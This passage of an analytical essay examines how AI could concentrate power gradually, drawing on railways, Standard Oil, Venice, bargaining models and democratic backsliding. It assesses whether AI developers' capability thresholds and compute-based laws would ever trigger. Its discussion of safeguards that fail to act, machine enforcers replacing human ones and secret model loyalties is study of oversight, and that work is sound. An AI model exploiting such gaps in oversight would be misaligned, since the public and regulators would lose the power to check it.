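Zuckerman's argument is mainly about politics. Railways needed so much capital that few could build them, and the owners decided which land would be valuable by choosing where to lay track. Businessmen formed trusts that set monopoly prices and bribed politicians to leave them alone. Reforms such as the secret ballot, votes on citizens' proposals and investigative journalism came only decades later. Zuckerman expects AI companies to gain a similar hidden influence as people come to rely on them for information.

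Financial crashes concentrated US railroad ownership further. After the panic of 1893, companies owning about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged many of them. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the network. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a similar crash could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

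Standard Oil grew alongside the railways and partly because of them. In 1870, John D. Rockefeller's company had no more than a tenth of American oil refining. It shipped so much oil that it could demand secret discounts from the railways that its competitors didn't get, and it bought many of those competitors out. By about 1880 it controlled around 90% of refining, as large a share as TSMC now has in advanced chip packaging. The American economy was growing at about 4% a year, and roughly half of that came from population growth.

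The checks were slow, and the company was good at getting round them. Congress created a railway regulator in 1887 but gave it no clear power to set maximum rates until 1906. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited monopolisation. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the local Standard company to leave the trust, but the owners eventually reorganised the business under New Jersey's more accommodating laws. The federal government sued in 1906, after the journalist Ida Tarbell had exposed the company's methods, and in 1911 the Supreme Court split Standard into 34 companies.

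By the time Standard Oil was broken up, its share of refining had already fallen to around two-thirds, because new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had brought in competitors. The breakup succeeded in dispersing power but not wealth. Each shareholder received a stake in all 34 companies, and the stakes rose in value. Rockefeller became richer than ever, though he could no longer run the whole industry from one office.

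### The cases side by side

| Case | Growth of output | Whose share rose | What the checks did | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British manufacturing, 1750–1900 | 1.7% a year | Britain, from 1.9% to 22.9% of the world total in 1880 | Rival countries copied British methods | After 1880, in favour of the United States and Germany |
| European conquest, 1492–1914 | Slow throughout, even in Europe | Europeans, to 84% of the globe | Local resistance delayed conquest but seldom stopped it | Mostly after 1945 |
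| East India Company, 1757–1858 | 0.9% to 2.4% in Britain | The Company, from a few ports to most of India | Parliament acted once the Company needed money | Ministers took over in 1858, Indians in 1947 |
| British capital owners, 1770–1860 | 0.9% to 2.4% | Capital, from 17% to 31% of income (Crafts) or 22% to 47% (Allen) | Very little, as few workers could vote | Wages caught up after about 1840 |
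| Venice, 1297–1323 | Unknown, but slow | A fixed set of families, to all council seats | Parliament voted for the closure, and revolts failed | Only by foreign conquest in 1797 |
| Standard Oil, 1870–1911 | About 4% in the United States | One company, from a tenth or less of refining to 90% | State courts failed, and a federal court succeeded | 1911, with help from competitors |

In the cases where a check worked, the people who held it were outside the group gaining power, had power of their own, and stood to gain by acting. This was true of the governments of Germany and the United States, British ministers in 1784, and the American federal government in 1906. In Venice, the body that could have blocked the concentration of power was made up of the people who stood to benefit from it.

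### Technologies that spread power or did neither

This list includes only cases where power became concentrated, so it can't show how often that happens. The cases show that power can become concentrated when growth is slow, but they can't show that slow growth makes this likely, because there has never been explosive growth to compare them with.

Printing is a counterexample, because it spread power more than it concentrated it. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first books in the 1450s, more than 200 European towns had presses, which had printed millions of copies. A press cost little enough for a craftsman with a backer to own one, and an author banned by one prince could often publish in the next prince's territory. The Catholic Church had suppressed earlier heresies, but it could not stop Martin Luther's pamphlets after 1517. Printing spread power much less where one government could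 decide who owned a press. In England, a London guild held a near-monopoly on printing from 1557, and censorship before publication lasted, with interruptions, until 1695.

Electricity is harder to classify. Small electric motors let workshops buy just the power they needed, whereas previously only a large factory could justify a steam engine. But by 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry in the United States. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest, and state commissions regulated prices. The companies had lobbied hard and corrupted some politicians, but they never came close to governing the country. A household depends on its power company for one standard product, and the company has no say in how the household uses it.

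Venice also belongs on this side of the comparison, because for more than two centuries its trade helped to create a parliament, before the same trade supported an oligarchy. Trade spread power until the people in charge found a way to keep newcomers out. Printing fits this pattern too. The pattern is a reason to watch for the point when a technology's owners can exclude others through licences, scarce equipment or control of the law.

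To estimate fairly how often technology concentrates power, we would need a list of important inventions chosen without regard to who gained from them. Two or three counterexamples are enough to show that it doesn't always do so.

### Where AI differs

The most worrying difference is that everyone who gained power in these cases still needed large numbers of people. The East India Company ruled through Indian soldiers, and when enough of them rebelled, it lost India. An army of machines that obeyed its owner would have removed that danger. AI is also useful for far more purposes than oil or galleys. Standard Oil's control of oil let it overcharge customers, but a company that controlled AI could also use it to read people's messages, advise governments and guard rulers.

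Wages may not recover as they did after 1840. In Allen's account, accumulating capital eventually raised wages because machines needed people to run them. If AI systems can run the machines, more capital could instead reduce the demand for workers. On the smooth path, some essential tasks still need people, so capital accumulation might still raise wages for those who do them.

Other differences are more encouraging. Standard Oil became dominant ten years before the United States had a national antitrust law, whereas AI companies have faced competition authorities, a mass electorate and an inquisitive press from the start. Venice also had unusually strong institutions for its time, though, and its leading families used them to shut others out of power. Competitors can also copy leaders faster now. The United States needed most of a century to overtake British industry, while the best open-weight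 models are only months behind the leading models. The chips they run on are much harder to copy, though.

AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas a banker who bought a bankrupt railway in 1895 owned track that would last for decades. Anyone who bought AI companies' assets after a crash would have to keep spending to stay ahead, so Wheeler's warning is somewhat less alarming for chips than for buildings, power connections and customers.

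The journalist Derek Thompson notes that the American government backed the transcontinental railways with loans and land, while private companies pay for most AI infrastructure. This difference could make AI either more or less likely to concentrate power than the railways were. Public funding gave the government a chance to set conditions on the railways, but it largely wasted that chance. The government has less leverage over what AI companies build with private money, but those companies also have less reason to capture the government.

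Speed probably matters most. The American government broke up Standard Oil about thirty years after the company came to dominate its industry, and that was one of the quicker corrections. In the worked example, the group's share of all income rises from 5% to 41% in thirty years.

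## Why slow seizures of power meet less resistance than sudden ones

Suppose a ruler takes something worth 3 from the public, and people would lose 5 by resisting. They lose less by giving way. The ruler then takes another 3, and after twenty steps people have lost 60. If he had tried to take all 60 at once, they would have accepted the loss of 5 and resisted.

The example works only if people judge each step separately. Anyone who looked ahead would resist the first step, because accepting a loss of 5 today would prevent losses totaling 60. Impatience is a poor explanation for the lack of resistance, because people would have to care less than 40% as much about each loss as about the one before it for the total to seem smaller than 5.

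A better explanation is that people don't know how far the ruler will go. Suppose each step does them 3 units of harm, resisting does them 5, and the ruler will take either one step or all twenty. If resistance has a one-in-five chance of stopping him for good, it is worthwhile only if people think it at least 39% likely that he will take all twenty steps. If resistance were certain to stop him for good, a 4% chance would be enough. If it stops only the current step and he can try again next year, resisting is never worthwhile, because each time people suffer 5 units of harm to prevent 3.

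### Giving way with open eyes

People may give way even when they know exactly what is coming. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that share a territory. Each year the first state announces a new division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory permanently. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so any land the second state gives up makes it less likely to win a later war.

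The second state isn't choosing between fighting now and losing everything, because it can still fight next year. It compares a war now with one more year of peace followed by a slightly less promising war. The first state demands exactly enough to make these equal:

(1 − p(old x)) / (1 − δ) − c = (1 − new x) + δ × [(1 − p(new x)) / (1 − δ) − c].

Here x is the first state's share of the territory, p(x) is its chance of winning a war with that share, c is the cost of war to the second state, and δ is the weight people give to next year compared with this one. In the simplest case, the chance of winning equals the share of territory, and the first state takes an extra c × (1 − δ)² every year.

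If a war costs as much as the whole territory yields in two years, and δ is 0.9, the first state takes 2% of the territory a year. A neighbour that starts with half of the land loses all of it in 25 years without a war. If people are more patient and δ is 0.95, the first state takes only 0.5% a year, and the neighbour loses everything in a century.

The second state's total losses, discounted to the present, equal c, the amount it would have lost by going to war. By its own calculation, giving way is therefore not a mistake, although the people alive in the twenty-fifth year may disagree. Because the losses are no greater than c, Fearon's model can't by itself explain the example of the twenty steps, in which giving way leads to far greater losses than resisting would.

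If a small gain greatly improves the odds of winning, the side that starts ahead ends up with nearly everything in the long run, but if it improves them only a little, the concessions stop at a rough balance. AI could produce either result. Computing power that helps its owner acquire more of it favours the side that is ahead, while nuclear weapons let a much weaker state hold out.

Fearon suggests that the same problem could arise between a dictator and an opposition group. But he assumes that each side acts as one, that both know the odds, and that small concessions change the odds only slightly. A population can't act as one so easily, and outsiders don't know what AI companies' unreleased models can do. A small concession may also change the odds sharply. In the earlier example of an order that 100 people could refuse, replacing the last ten with machines did far more to guarantee obedience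 than replacing the first fifty. In Fearon's model, war can break out at such a jump because nobody believes a promise to stop just beyond it. A ruler should therefore expect the most resistance to the last few replacements, if those being replaced understand what is at stake.

### Why a sudden shift provokes a fight

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything and would be better off with a deal. The side that is about to become stronger would like to buy peace with promises. Once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep them, and its rival knows this. The declining side fights if

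value of fighting now > everything there is to share this year + δ × (the most that the rival could credibly leave it from next year on).

Suppose two evenly matched sides share an income of 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it and give the winner the rest. If both sides value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's (δ = 0.9), all present and future income is worth 10, so each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 from fighting now. If one side's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 90%, it will soon be able to secure 7.2 by force, so it can't credibly promise to leave its rival more than 2.8. Even if the declining side got all of this year's income, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2.8, or about 3.5, to it. This is less than the 4 it can expect from fighting now, so it attacks before the shift.

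If the other side's chance of winning rises by the same total amount, but at two percentage points a year for twenty years, peace can be worth about 6 to the declining side at the start, while war is still worth 4. Peace remains the better choice every year until the other side's chance of winning has reached 90%.

Powell finds this mechanism in models of wars between states, coups and democratic transitions, including Acemoglu and Robinson's. Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI project before it gets too far ahead rest on similar reasoning. That reasoning assumes everyone can see the shift coming, which is a weak assumption for AI. People resist a change when they can see it and expect it to be large, so a company or government that made a large advance in secret would change the balance of power suddenly without provoking resistance.

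### Agreeing that a line has been crossed

Each person in a crowd wants to resist only if others will, a problem that a single opponent doesn't face. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler falls if two groups of citizens resist together but survives if only one does. Suppose that each group loses 1 by resisting, and that the ruler takes 3 from the first group and gives part of it to the second. The second group has gained, so it doesn't resist. The first group knows this and doesn't resist either, because it would lose another 1 without removing the ruler.

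The ruler holds back only if both groups consider the same acts intolerable, no matter which group is hurt, and each expects the other to resist. A constitution can help by stating in advance which acts are intolerable. The limits are then self-enforcing, because respecting them is in the ruler's own interest.

People can resist a seizure of power together more easily when a single event, such as a cancelled election, gives them an obvious point at which to start. If a government instead makes twenty small changes to the rules for judges, broadcasters and electoral districts, people who would all resist the combined result may each start resisting at a different step. Gradually replacing an army's guards with AI poses the same problem, because hardly anyone has a settled view on what share could be machines before citizens should object. Surveillance makes it even harder to agree on a limit,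 because finding out what others think becomes dangerous.

Weingast assumes that a ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. AI threatens this assumption more than his others, because machines could do the work of supporters. Even perfect agreement among citizens might then not be enough to stop the ruler.

### Voters who watch it happen

In models of democratic decline, citizens resist by voting rather than rebelling. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten of these models. One, by the political scientist Milan Svolik, assumes that informed voters care about policy but also dislike electoral manipulation, and that their dislike grows with the square of the manipulation. A voter who thinks the incumbent's policies are better by 4 will tolerate manipulation of up to 2, while one who thinks they are better by 1 will tolerate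 only 1. The more polarized voters are, the more an incumbent can manipulate elections without losing their supporters.

Svolik's model covers a single election, so it explains why partisans tolerate one violation but not why a slow series of them works better. It still suggests a reason, because the voter's loss is the square of the manipulation's size. One manipulation of size 2 causes a loss of 4, whereas ten of size 0.2 cause a loss of 0.04 each, or 0.4 in total, if voters judge each one separately.

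*Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019) models the erosion of democracy as a series of steps. Voters in the model value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. Each step raises the incumbent's chance of staying in office against the voters' wishes. Even though nothing is hidden from voters, democracy can erode in two ways. If the incumbent is very popular, voters knowingly let him entrench himself because they don't expect to want anyone else. If he is very unpopular, he has nothing to gain from restraint because he expects to lose any fair election.

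The first of these is more relevant to AI. A government whose AI systems process every benefit claim overnight and answer every letter may deserve its popularity, and voters may see little reason to protect their ability to replace it. But both models assume that the people gaining power have to face an election, and the head of an AI company doesn't. Customers can leave, but that gives them no say in who runs the company.

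In another model, stealth does matter. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) assumes that voters can't tell whether a reformer simply wants new policies or is a would-be autocrat. Both types propose the same reform, as far-reaching as voters will accept, and voters may learn which type they elected only after he has used his new powers.

Courts and legislatures can fail for a different reason. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by William Howell and colleagues in which a legislature gives a president new powers because it might want him to use them in an emergency. If the legislature refuses his next request, he still keeps the powers he already has, so his authority only grows. A parliament deciding whether to give a security agency better AI is in much the same position.

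### What happens when the order of the steps changes

Researchers cannot easily use real cases to test whether slow seizures of power work better, because rulers choose their own pace. Leaders may go slowly because they expect strong resistance, and coups tend to happen where institutions are already weak. An experiment avoids this problem.

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a state governor from their own party who shared their policy views. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one participants said whether they would vote to remove him. Some saw six violations of democratic rules in order of increasing severity, starting with a ban on outside donations to help run elections and ending with a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission. Others saw the same violations in reverse or mixed order. A comparison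 group saw six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

| Order of violations | Would remove him after the first | After the second | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 30% | 46% | 18–19% |
| Most severe first | 52% | 68% | 18–19% |

In any given period, participants who saw the worst violations first were 32% more likely to turn against the governor. Starting small therefore delayed opposition but didn't prevent it, and by the sixth violation similar shares of the two groups had turned against him. The mixed order worked about as well for him as the gradual one, which suggests that the benefit comes from avoiding a shocking start and that steady escalation isn't necessary.

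The result probably overstates how well people defend democracy. Participants got a neutral description of every violation, with no excuses from the governor, and they gave up nothing by removing him. He also couldn't use his early violations to make the later votes harder to win, and that possibility is the main reason to worry about delay.

Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election fits the idea that a blatant violation provokes a reaction. The Turkish authorities cancelled the result after the ruling party narrowly lost. The opposition candidate had won by about 14,000 votes, and he won the rerun by about 800,000. The candidates and voters were the same, so the cancellation is the most likely explanation for the larger margin. According to Grillo and colleagues, Svolik found that changes in turnout mattered more than people switching sides. The government's growing control over courts and newspapers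 in earlier years had provoked no comparable reaction at the polls, and President Erdoğan won re-election in 2023.

Late one evening in December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law. Members of parliament climbed over fences to reach the chamber and, within three hours of the declaration, voted unanimously to end martial law. They impeached him eleven days later.

### How democracies decline now

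In 2016, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that military coups and open election-day fraud had become rarer, while executive aggrandizement had become more common. Executive aggrandizement is the gradual and mostly legal weakening of checks on elected leaders. Parliament or the voters usually approve each step, so opponents have no single event to rally against.

In 2018, the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg distinguished authoritarian collapse, a rapid and complete turn to dictatorship, from constitutional retrogression, a slower, partial and simultaneous decline in fair elections, free speech and the rule of law. They thought the American constitution protected fairly well against collapse but much less well against retrogression. Each change may be harmless on its own, and several may exist in healthy democracies, so a court that reviews them one by one may find nothing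 wrong. Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, similarly finds that incremental abuses divided and disoriented the opposition in sixteen countries. Small steps are only part of his explanation, which also includes polarization and rulers' control of the legislature.

The largest dataset on democracy comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, which relies on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The average country's score for liberal democracy has fallen by 10% since 2012, or less than 1% a year. When countries are weighted by population, the score has fallen by 30% since 2003, or about 1.6% a year, and is back to its 1978 level. Staffan Lindberg, the V-Dem Institute's founding director,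 says in Re: Russia that the present wave of autocratisation is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

The United States is the exception to this slow pace, and Nord and colleagues call its recent decline the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history. Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third on their scale in 2025 alone, while the measures for elections stayed stable. This complicates the contrast between slow and sudden seizures of power, because a leader can move very quickly through legal steps without any one of them looking like a coup.

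*Global Challenges to Democracy* describes a dispute over whether the experts who score countries on democracy have become stricter, which would make countries seem to decline when they haven't. Our World in Data (2022) compares the leading measures and finds a decline that is substantial but uncertain and limited. Measurements of slow change are especially vulnerable to this kind of error, because scores would fall in the same way if experts' standards tightened slightly each year as they would if democracy slightly weakened.

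### Hungary since 2010

Hungary was once a model of post-communist democracy. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* describes how Fidesz then used parliament to steadily concentrate power, passing laws that weakened the judiciary, the press and civil society.

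Many of the steps that gave Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, more power looked technical. One law lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the law in November 2012, but the government had already filled many of the vacancies, and few judges returned to their old posts. A new electoral system helped Fidesz keep its two-thirds majority in 2014 with 45% of the vote. In 2018, owners friendly to the government donated more than 400 newspapers, websites and broadcasters to a single foundation. Hungary held elections on schedule throughout, and its economy mostly grew at ordinary rates.

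Hungary's opposition had time to respond, but it was divided and for years failed to use that time. This changed in early 2024, after it emerged that the president, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse. She resigned, and Péter Magyar, an insider in Orbán's party, Fidesz, broke with it and built a rival movement within months. His party, Tisza, won the April 2026 election, ending Orbán's sixteen years in power.

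A slow seizure of power may leave time to respond, but the damage can take a long time to repair, even after the party responsible loses an election. When Fidesz lost in Hungary, the new government inherited constitutional judges, prosecutors and media regulators whom Fidesz had chosen for terms of nine or twelve years. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023 after eight years in government, but a president from its own camp could still veto laws to restore the independence of the courts.

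### How often slow declines reverse

Hungary and Poland fit a wider pattern. *Why Democracies Survive* examines evidence from 1920 to 2019 and finds that democracies have survived backsliding more often than they have broken down after it. Wealth and competition between parties seem to protect them. Nord and colleagues count 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, ten of which were recovering from a recent decline, but they warn that such recoveries can be fragile. Riedl (2025) introduces 15 case studies in which backsliding follows four pathways. Each pathway closes some arenas to the opposition while opening others, and several of the countries at least partly reversed the backsliding.

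These findings are strong evidence that gradual decline can be reversed, but weaker evidence that this will stay true with AI, because some of the things that protected democracies may not last. Rich countries have so far depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and nobody knows whether wealth would still protect democracy if it came mainly from machines.

Luck also helped some democracies survive. *Democracy in Trouble* compares pairs of similar countries in which elected leaders tried to dismantle democracy. The leaders used similar tactics, but those who failed had made critical errors, including major policy blunders. A leader with better advice and closer surveillance might make fewer such errors. Hungary's recovery also relied on an insider who defected, and a government run largely by AI would have fewer insiders who could do so.

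Sixteen years is fairly short by the standards of the smooth path. In the worked example, the group's share of income would have risen from 5% to about 15% by then, and everyone else would still be getting richer. Hungarians could also remove Orbán in a single day, because his power depended on an office that came up for election every four years, while the owners of AI companies face no such vote.

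## Testing safeguards that wait for a trigger

Most safeguards for advanced AI do nothing until a trigger occurs, such as a model passing a test or one company buying another. An election, by contrast, takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Anyone relying on a triggered safeguard should check whether it would ever take effect if AI concentrated power without explosive economic growth, and when.

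### A test in four steps

1. Name the trigger. Find the sentence in the law, contract or policy that states what has to happen, and who decides that it has.
2. Say what the trigger measures, which is often narrower than the danger people hope it will catch.
3. Run the worked example through it, with a group whose share of income rises from 5% to 50% in 33 years while the economy always grows 3%.
4. Record the year in which the safeguard acts, and whether power is still divided by then.

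The last step needs a deadline. Power is still divided as long as people outside the group can overrule it, but the worked example tracks only income, so it can't show when they lose that ability, and a date has to be used instead. Year 26 is a reasonable choice because by then the group has 30% of all income, everyone else's income is about to fall, and a state that taxes all income equally depends on the group for revenue about as much as Norway does on oil. An assessor in a country with weak courts should pick an earlier year.

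Writing down what the safeguard does once it acts is also useful, because a safeguard can act on time and still do nothing about the concentration of power.

### Events, levels, speeds and declarations

An **event** trigger activates when something happens on a particular day, such as a merger or an accident. The worked example includes no such events, so these triggers would activate only if the group happened to cause one.

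A **level** trigger waits for a quantity to pass a fixed value. The group's share of income reaches a level L after

ln(L / 5%) / 0.07 years.

A safeguard that triggers when the right quantity reaches a set level will always act eventually. It acts after 10 years if the level is 10% and after 26 years if the level is 30%, so choosing the higher level delays it by 16 years.

A **speed** trigger activates when something changes quickly enough. The group's income always grows 10% a year and the economy always grows 3%, so a trigger set to activate when either rate doubles never does. A trigger based on the yearly increase in the group's share of total income would activate, because that increase grows from 0.35 percentage points at the start to one point in year 15 and two in year 25.

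A **declaration** trigger waits for a named person or body to announce that a condition holds. The worked example can't provide a date for that announcement. The important factors are who makes it, what information they can see, and what they stand to lose by making it.

Many real triggers combine the two kinds and have the weaknesses of both. For instance, a company may have to declare that a speed has doubled.

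### What the AI companies' thresholds measure

The leading developers have published frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each requires. The thresholds describe models and the pace of research, but not the developer's income or its hold over a government. A group that grew rich by owning chips could follow every step of the worked example without training a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They do not cover persuasion, one of the abilities most relevant to political power. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework,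 partly by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

In August 2026 one of these levels affected OpenAI's model training. After a few days of tests on a new model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models. The largest planned training run was still on hold, and the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level.

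This is good evidence that a level trigger can slow down a company with strong commercial reasons to hurry. But the trigger may not explain all of the slowdown, because a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had alarmed OpenAI in the same weeks. The company also had to work out much of its response after the fact. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical capabilities.

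Level triggers of this kind should still work on the smooth path, because a model that gets a little better every year will eventually pass any fixed test. But the test was for hacking, so the response will concern hacking too. OpenAI delayed Astra to stop the model from attacking computer systems, and we shouldn't expect the same rule to limit OpenAI's market share.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closer to addressing political power. One of its "critical capability levels" is for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. That level could catch a very persuasive chatbot, but it would be much less likely to catch an assistant whose owner gradually changes which news it leaves out over the years, because leaving out news takes no unusual ability. Another level is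 a speed trigger for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

### A threshold that excludes steady progress

The most detailed speed trigger is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets a threshold for AI that automates research, partly because fast progress in some fields could disrupt "the global balance of power". Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed in early December.

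Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also cross it if it observed or expected AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without AI's help and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. This second condition also requires that automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

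The policy measures progress by multiplying gains. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times better in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Progress at double the normal rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic clarified that constant or slowing progress would not meet its threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Suppose progress would slow from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the company has not crossed the threshold. The clarification makes sense for detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. But it also means that AI could take over a large part of the research without triggering this part of the policy, as long as the pace stayed steady.

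The first route requires AI to reach a certain level of capability, so steady progress could meet it, but that is late for preventing a concentration of power. By the time AI can replace all the researchers, the company no longer needs the employees who are best placed to notice a misuse of its models and refuse to help.

### Deciding that the threshold has been crossed

Even a precise definition leaves a lot to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so was more subjective than it would like. Most of the tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

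By August the company still judged that it had not reached the doubling, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the unredacted report, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

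On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A week earlier, it had acknowledged that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened. Zinner found no separate announcement, and notes that in the filing Anthropic didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects. METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic was worried about helping competitors.

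So a speed trigger for AI research has gone off while the economy was growing at ordinary rates. Such a trigger is useless only if it measures something that doesn't change abruptly.

Delays in measurement also matter less when change is slow. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which is a long time if the pace of research is doubling. In the worked example, the group's share of income rises from 5% to just under 5.2% in six months, so a delay of that length does little harm. The difficulty in that case is choosing the right quantity to measure.

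### What follows from crossing it

Anthropic does not have to stop if its models cross its threshold. Its original policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of its own plans and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

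Anthropic now commits to delays in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong protections, and its own are weaker. Neither applies if several developers have similarly capable models and at least one lacks strong protections. Many people count on close rivals to keep power divided, but their presence can stop the strictest part of this safeguard from applying, though Anthropic can still choose to pause.

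Some of the plans that do apply bear directly on power. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on how its models may be used. Such controls would be a real obstacle to the secret loyalties that Forethought warned about, but Anthropic says it can't promise to adopt them on its own.

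thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the company's rules as "serious but not literal". That seems fair. A company that writes the rule, measures the result and decides what follows can act early and in good faith, as Anthropic may have done in November. It can also change its mind, and outsiders would have little to hold it to.

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it. The company wanted stronger safeguards against misuse and unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when developers must pause training. The decision would then rest with somebody who doesn't profit from the model. But this would also give a government agency, and whoever controls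 it, the power to stop any AI company, so the law would need to let courts review its decisions.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit could prevent a sudden leap by one company, but it would have no effect if progress were already slow. If it did slow everyone down, rivals would also take longer to match the leader's existing secrets, as Kokotajlo's review implies.

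### Computing thresholds in European and American law

Lawmakers wanted a trigger that would be hard to dispute, so they chose the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include how many businesses and people use them.

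California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's, is due to take effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

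These thresholds are now low for a large developer. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At that rate, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than two days.

In the worked example, any leading developer in the group would therefore pass both thresholds in year 0. The laws would start to apply long before the deadline, while power is still divided, but the duties they impose have little effect on how power is distributed. A developer also triggers each law only once. After it passes 10²⁵, the law treats it the same whether its owners receive 5% of the world's income or 50%.

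California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon, a cyberattack, or an AI system acting without proper human control. By year 30 of the worked example, everyone else's income is falling by 1.8% a year. If world output started at $120 trillion, that is a loss of about $3 trillion a year, but the definition doesn't cover it because there is no incident and lost income isn't property damage.

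These laws are still reasonable, because they were meant to prevent attacks and accidents, and that requires a threshold that takes effect early. The European law could do somewhat more, because its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The Commission could use that definition to ask a developer about its influence over public information. But the code of practice that developers can follow to comply concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

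Computing thresholds also become outdated. If training becomes three times more efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, well below both limits. A small developer could then build it without triggering either law. That would be a safety concern, though it might help keep power divided.

### Merger review and deals that avoid it

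Merger review is the only safeguard here meant to prevent a form of concentrated power. Its trigger is an event, a proposed deal. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before most deals above a certain value ($133.9 million in 2026), then wait while officials decide whether to object.

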